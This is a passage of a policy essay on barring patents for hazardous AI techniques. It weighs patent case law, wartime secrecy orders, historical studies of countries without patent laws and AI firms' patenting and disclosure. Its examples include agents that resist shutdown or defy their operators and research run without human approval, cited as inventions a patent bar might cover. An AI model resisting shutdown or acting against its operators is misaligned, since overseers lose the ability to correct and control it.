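| Shutdown resistance | Misses, unless limited to authorised commands | Probably catches | Probably catches | Misses | Catches |
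| Vulnerability finding | Misses | Unclear | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Safety test | Misses | Misses | Depends on how it works | Misses | Misses |

The list does best partly because its items were chosen with these claims in mind. It would probably do worse on inventions from two years after the agency wrote it, which would be a fairer test. Even so, it is the only one of the five that lets officials correct a mistake without rewriting the whole definition.

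### The case against excluding AI

USPTO policy currently favors treating AI techniques as eligible for patents. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, inventors at Google DeepMind sought a patent on a way to train one model on a series of tasks without it losing its skill at the earlier ones. A USPTO board agreed with the examiner that the invention was obvious, and on its own initiative also rejected it as an abstract idea. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, withdrew the abstract-idea rejection but left the obviousness rejection in place. The office later made the panel's decision a precedent for its other judges.

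The panel found that the claims improved how the model itself worked, for instance by reducing the storage it needed. It also warned that excluding AI inventions as a category would threaten American leadership in the field. It said the proper way to limit the scope of patents is to apply the ordinary requirements that an invention be new, not obvious and well described.

*Desjardins* interprets existing law, so it would not stop Congress from enacting a bar. Its policy argument is strongest against a definition that covers methods of making training cheaper, because the DeepMind method itself improved training. Companies spend heavily on such improvements, and a patent gives them a reason to publish what they find. The argument is much weaker against refusing a patent on an agent that defies its operators, since American leadership hardly depends on such a patent. The panel's warning was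 also a prediction, made without any finding about how much AI companies rely on patents.

### What software patents already exclude

Congress would add a bar to a field where many applications already fail. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), an examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive. Running the idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit used this test to invalidate patents on scheduling events and television broadcasts with machine learning, because the patents only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data.

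These limits have little to do with danger. A tool that simply asks an ordinary language model to find flaws in software might be ineligible for a patent under *Recentive*, however much damage it could do. A cheaper training method would have a good chance of being eligible under *Desjardins*, even though it could help many more people build dangerous systems.

The five test claims would probably fail as written, because they state results without explaining how to achieve them. A real applicant would claim a series of steps, such as calculating one quantity, comparing it with another and changing certain weights. Because the hazard lies in the result, an examiner applying any of the five definitions would have to work out from the steps what the technique does, and the applicant would have every reason to describe it blandly. Applicants could also describe bomb parts blandly, but an engineer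 could at least compare the drawing of a part with a bomb.

### Who would decide

Staff who screen patent applications for atomic subject matter can usually recognise a reactor or a centrifuge, but recognising a hazardous AI technique may require experiments. Patent examiners don't run experiments, so a technical agency would have to give them an opinion.

Several agencies could decide which techniques are hazardous. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. Referrals would be simple because the USPTO is in the same department. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing advanced systems, according to Roll Call. That department might learn of some techniques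 before the USPTO did. S. 2938 would give its powers to the Secretary of Energy, whose department already applies the Atomic Energy Act.

A safety agency might exclude too much, because the public would blame it for a disaster but not for a lost patent. *Brueckner* is some evidence against this, since the Department of Energy wanted a narrower bar than the patent officials did. A sensible division of responsibility would let the agency write the list and advise on individual applications within a fixed time, perhaps the 90 days that section 152 allows for claiming government ownership. The USPTO would decide and give reasons, and the applicant could appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board and then to a court.

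### Keeping the class up to date

S. 2938 has a useful procedure for changing its definition of an advanced system. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by rule, but Congress must approve it, according to Congress Docket. The Secretary would also have 360 days after enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal arrangements, according to the text on congress.wiki, an unofficial site.

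Requiring Congress to approve each addition to the list would keep an agency from quietly extending the patent bar to the whole industry, but approval could take longer than a technique stays new. One compromise is to let the agency add an item for a year, then drop it unless Congress has confirmed it. The agency should also have to review old items, because a technique that every company uses no longer qualifies for a patent, and keeping it on the list would only confuse examiners.

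Additions to the agency's list of hazardous techniques should apply only to patent applications filed afterwards. Suppose a company applies to patent a shutdown-resistant agent in January 2027 and the agency lists the technique in March. Rejecting the January application might lead to the kind of compensation dispute that James Hobbs had over his pending valve patents. Under this rule, the company could still get a patent on a technique that the agency considers hazardous, but this is less serious because a separate ban would still apply to the company.

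### Claims with a harmless use

For dual-use inventions, the second sentence of the draft would copy section 151(b) and remove the owner's rights only over the prohibited use. The owner of a patent on a vulnerability finder could still sue a rival security company for infringement, but not criminals who use the finder in a prohibited system. Losing that right would matter little, because criminals would not pay royalties anyway.

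The rule could encourage the hazardous use if that use were legal. Suppose the owner of a patent on an automated research system charges 2 per cent of revenue for a licence, and the law removes the patent rights over research without human approval but does not forbid such research. A competitor could then avoid the royalty by dismissing the people who approve each change. Section 151(b) avoids this because private companies may not build atomic weapons. An AI version should remove patent rights only over uses that the legislature has already banned.

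Safety tests need an exemption because they deliberately produce the behaviour the law is meant to prevent. An exemption for "safety research" would encourage applicants to describe attack tools as tests. The exemption could instead cover claims limited to testing a model in isolation and recording the result. An applicant who relabelled an attack tool would then get a patent only on using it as a test, not on using it to attack anyone.

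## Whether denying patents suppresses a technology

Even if a legislature defined hazardous AI techniques well, barring patents on them might change little. The bar might slow their development, or developers might keep developing them in secret.

### Two arguments about what a bar does

The argument that a bar suppresses a technology has three premises:

- Developers work on the technology largely because they hope for a patent.
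- A bar removes that hope.
- Nothing else, such as sales, prestige or government money, gives them enough reason to continue.

The argument that a bar only hides the technology starts from a different view of what motivates developers:

- Developers have enough other reasons to continue.
- If they could get a patent, they would disclose the method in order to get it.
- Without the prospect of a patent, they keep the method secret.

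Both arguments assume that developers would otherwise have applied for patents. If a company never meant to apply, a bar doesn't reduce its incentive to develop the technology or deprive the public of a patent application to read.

If a company hides a method because it can't patent it, other researchers can't build on it, so the field may slow down even though the company continues its work. A bar on patents might also speed up some research, because nobody has to pay royalties or fear a patent lawsuit. A clause in the 1946 Act freed nuclear research from patent claims for this purpose.

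### Countries without patent laws

Some European countries had no patent system for part of the nineteenth century, so we can see how inventors managed without one. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, classified 32,952 exhibits from the catalogues of the world's fairs in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. National committees chose exhibits for their novelty and usefulness, whether or not the inventor had a patent. Switzerland had no patent law in either year. Denmark had only a rudimentary one in 1851, and the Netherlands abolished its law in 1869.

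Switzerland had no patent law in 1851, yet it sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to that year's world's fair in London, second only to Belgium with 117. Denmark, which also had no patent law, sent 37, the median. Swiss exhibits also did well in the competition for the top medals. After Moser adjusted for population and for which country was the host, patent laws no longer clearly predicted how much a country exhibited.

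This does not prove that patents have no effect on the amount of invention. All three countries were small, so the effect of their patent laws is hard to separate from the effect of their size. They could also copy foreign inventions freely, which may have made up for weaker incentives at home.

Patent laws had a clearer effect on what people invented. In 1851 scientific instruments made up 28 per cent of exhibits from countries without patents and 8 per cent of those from countries with patents. In the Netherlands, food processing rose from 11 per cent of exhibits in 1851 to about 36 per cent in 1876, after it had abolished patents. Inventors in both industries could keep their methods secret. Twelve German experts failed to reconstruct a Swiss watch spring, and a Dutch margarine company, Van den Bergh, kept an improved recipe from its main rival for decades. In Britain, which had patents,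 fewer than 9 per cent of instrument exhibits mentioned a patent, compared with almost 39 per cent of manufacturing machinery exhibits.

A bar on patenting some AI techniques might push research towards other techniques, but mainly if the barred ones are hard to keep secret. A competitor can buy a robot and take it apart, but a training method used only inside a company's data centre is easier to keep secret. The shift could be larger than in the countries Moser studied, which refused patents on almost everything, because inventors barred from patenting one class of invention could still patent others.

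### How much a patent adds to a secret

Moser's model of the choice between patents and secrecy helps to explain why some inventors would barely notice a bar. In a slightly adapted version, an invention earns *R* in its first year, and a fraction *d* of its earnings survives each further year as it becomes outdated. A patent protects it for *T* years. Without a patent, only a smaller fraction *s* survives each year, because the secret may also leak. The total earnings are:

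- with a patent: *R*(1 − *d<sup>T</sup>*)/(1 − *d*)
- with a secret: *R*/(1 − *s*)

Suppose a patent lasts 20 years and a secret has a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year. For a machine that loses 5 per cent of its value a year, the patent is worth 12.8 times the first year's earnings and the secret 6.9 times, so refusing the patent costs the inventor nearly half of what the patent would be worth. For a training method that loses half its value every year, the figures are 2.0 and 1.8, and refusing the patent costs the inventor about 9 per cent.

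These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the company keeps its secret. AI researchers often change companies and take their knowledge with them. If the training method had a 50 per cent chance of leaking each year, the inventor would lose a third. But the model leaves out the years an applicant waits for a patent, which matter most for methods that soon become outdated.

Most manufacturers don't treat patents as their main protection. Moser cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturing firms in which secrecy was the most used method in 17 of 33 industries and patents in only two.

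### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The strongest evidence that withholding patents can discourage companies comes from wartime secrecy orders. The US Patent Office imposed these orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and lifted most of them at once in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) identified 8,475 of these applications in government records and studied the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

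Gross compared companies' patenting before and after World War II. The larger the share of a company's wartime applications that the Patent Office had ordered secret, the more likely the company was to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It appeared mainly in small companies and in companies without contracts from the OSRD, the wartime research agency. Companies with a government customer apparently had less need for patents.

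These companies might have patented less because they invented less, or because they kept more of their inventions as trade secrets. Gross favours the first explanation, because large companies would have reacted more strongly if companies had only switched from patents to secrecy. This inference is reasonable, but it isn't a direct measure of research.

The orders also slowed work by other inventors. An application from 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with other patents of the same class and year. After this adjustment, among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. The gap was largest for inventions from three to four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed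 this work rather than prevented it.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched DuPont's chemical catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10 per cent of terms from patents that officials had not considered for secrecy. The orders kept information from spreading as well. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945.

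However, the orders went much further than a patent bar, because an inventor could go to prison for disclosing the invention and might be unable to sell it. A bar would probably discourage companies much less. In August 1945, officials discussing a peacetime version of the program feared that it would slow technical progress and drive invention underground.

### What earlier publication did

A 1999 change in American law shows the value of disclosure when inventors can still get patents. Under the old rules, the USPTO published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing, so it never published rejected applications. Applications filed from 29 November 2000 normally became public after 18 months, though applicants could opt out if they gave up foreign protection. Opponents, including 26 Nobel laureates, had warned that earlier publication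 would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested the effect of publishing patent applications at 18 months. They compared 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with European applications for the same inventions, which the European Patent Office already published at 18 months. After the US adopted the same rule, US patents received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents over ten years, and the citations came sooner. Very similar patents began to overlap less, which suggests that companies were duplicating less of each other's work.

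Research spending rose too. Companies gained more from the change in fields where patents had been slow to issue. Hegde and colleagues found that spending on research and development was about 4 per cent higher for every 16 months or so of earlier publication.

If publishing inventions earlier helps later inventors, never publishing them should usually hinder those inventors. So even if a bar only kept hazardous techniques secret, it might slow their development somewhat, because fewer people could improve on them. The secrecy would also make the techniques harder for safety researchers to study.

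The effect could be small in AI, though. The figures are averages across many industries, and AI researchers learn a great deal from papers and shared code. Some legal scholars also doubt that patents teach much, because patent lawyers have good reason to disclose as little as they can.

### What the nuclear record can show

The bar on atomic weapons patents is a poor test of whether denying patents suppresses a technology. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, six years after Congress imposed the bar. But the government paid for the work and was the only lawful customer, so a private inventor would have had little to gain from a patent. The born-secret rules would also have restricted disclosure even if patents had been allowed.

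The record shows that denying patents doesn't stop a technology that a government wants and is willing to pay for. This would matter for an AI technique that an army wanted, but it is little evidence about techniques that private companies develop with their own money.

Civilian nuclear technology is also a poor test. Congress lifted the bar on patents for producing fissionable material in 1954, but it opened the industry to private companies at the same time, so the industry's later growth could have come from either change.

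### What AI companies patent

The largest patent owners in AI are mostly not the companies best known for advanced models. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), citing the patent data company IFI Claims, reports that Samsung filed 682 US applications in 2025, Google 671, Microsoft 585, OpenAI 27 and Anthropic seven. DeepSeek and xAI filed no AI applications. Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* quotes IFI's explanation that some AI companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets.

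Anthropic has filed even fewer patents of its own than these figures suggest. According to PatentVest, a patent analysis company, Anthropic owns about 17 patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) but originally filed only about one of them. It bought nearly all the others, the oldest of which came from IBM. The one it developed covers an AI agent that operates a computer, which is a product rather than a training method. PatentVest also warns that such counts are always out of date, because applications stay hidden for about 18 months.

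The wider industry is patenting much more. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) counts more than 56,000 new patent families on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, more than in the preceding decade. Many of these are only applications, which patent offices may reject.

A bar on patents would therefore take very little from OpenAI or Anthropic. It would take more from Google, Microsoft and Samsung, but they also have other reasons to develop AI techniques, since they have products to sell and competitors to keep up with.

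Anthropic's plans show how strong incentives other than patents can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Automated AI research is one of the techniques a legislature would most want to exclude from patenting, but it also seems to be the one companies are least likely to abandon for lack of a patent.

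Smaller companies might react differently. A start-up with one good method and no product may need a patent to convince investors that a larger company won't copy the method. Gross's results for small companies make this more plausible. A bar on patents could discourage some newcomers while leaving the richest developers almost unaffected.

### What AI companies publish and withhold

A company without patents can still publish its methods. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining how it trained the model. Publishing can attract users and researchers and make a company's method the one that others adopt.

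Companies sometimes publish for reasons other than patents. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Google received a US patent on it in 2019. The researchers might well have published without the prospect of a patent, since AI researchers build their reputations on papers.

Some companies keep important methods secret even though they could apply for patents. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size and training details out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

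A more recent example concerns automated AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions about risk. It could also say what kinds of evidence were missing, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

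Anthropic's explanation could reflect commercial interest, concern about dangerous progress elsewhere, or both. Either way, the company kept the information secret even though it was free to seek patents, so a bar on patents would add little secrecy.

The public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also lacked five passages that METR had seen, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR saw a private version of the August report as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

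This kind of access can let outsiders learn about a hazardous technique without making it public, whereas a patent discloses a technique by publishing it. But the evaluator can examine only what the company lets it see, unless the law gives it more power.

The argument that denying patents would increase secrecy is weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they disclose little through patents now. It is stronger for companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose hundreds of applications eventually become public, though less disclosure would be lost if the same researchers also published papers.

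### Patents as a way to restrain a technology

Some people who worry about a technology might prefer to patent it, because a patent owner can refuse to license dangerous uses or set conditions on a license. Szilard hoped for this kind of influence when he tried to keep the rights to his chain-reaction work.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR is a modern example. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important US patents on using it in plant and animal cells. In 2016 the Broad licensed the seed company Monsanto to use CRISPR in crops, but not to create gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It also barred Monsanto from making sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones each year, and from working on tobacco for smoking. Its licensing terms exclude editing human embryos to produce children.

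Such terms can work well with a company like Monsanto, which wants access to the technology and has a lot to lose in court, but they do not bind people who never ask for a licence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later imprisoned him under criminal law for practising medicine illegally, not for breaching a licence, and this came too late to prevent the births.

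As with government ownership, this restraint ends when the patent expires. The Broad's earliest CRISPR patents should expire in the early 2030s, and patent law will then not stop anyone in the United States from using those inventions for gene drives. Expiry matters less for AI, because many techniques will be outdated long before a 20-year patent term ends.

National borders are a bigger problem, because a US patent does not stop a company in another country from training a model with the patented method. US law restricts imports of products made by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that the restriction covers physical goods and not information. The foreign company could therefore probably sell Americans access to the finished model without infringing the patent.

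The most serious weakness of using patents to restrict a technology is that a patent publishes the method. A reader may need only a programmer and rented computers to copy an AI technique, whereas building a gene drive requires a laboratory and living organisms.

The owner would also have trouble finding out who was using the technique. A patent owner can test a farmer's seeds, but a training run takes place inside a private data centre and may leave no clear trace in the finished model. The restraint also depends on who owns the patent. Patents can be sold, as Anthropic's purchases show, and a new owner may prefer royalties to restrictions.

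Restrictive licensing is most useful against law-abiding companies in countries where the owner has a patent. A bar on patents would take this option away from an inventor who wanted to limit a hazardous technique. This loss would be small if the legislature also banned the dangerous use.

### How to tell suppression from secrecy

If a legislature barred patents on a hazardous AI technique, the two arguments would predict different results, though not in every respect.

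| What to measure | If the bar suppresses the technique | If the bar only hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Fall | Fall |
| Papers and shared code | Fall | Fall |
| Spending, staff and computing power for the technique | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Abilities that depend on the technique | Improve more slowly | Improve about as before |
| Findings of evaluators inside companies | Little use of the technique | Regular use, missing from public reports |

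Patent applications and papers are the easiest to count, but they would fall in both cases. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on patents, as Moser had with the exhibits. Spending is a good candidate if companies have to report it to a regulator. Abilities are a less reliable measure, because a company might reach the same result by another method.

They would also need a comparison, since AI may speed up or slow down for other reasons. They could compare the barred technique with similar techniques that companies can still patent, or compare companies with each other. If Google and Samsung cut their work on the barred technique while Anthropic and OpenAI continued as before, the loss of patents would be a likely cause. If all four cut it at once, a new safety law or a shortage of chips might be a better explanation.

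Researchers could study this question without waiting for a new law, because *Ex parte Desjardins* made patents on some training methods easier to get in September 2025. If patents strongly motivate this work, companies should have put more effort into the affected methods than into similar ones that were already patentable. If patents mainly affect secrecy, companies should disclose more about the same amount of work. The first applications filed after the decision will generally become public in spring 2027, but evidence about effort will have to come from inside the companies.
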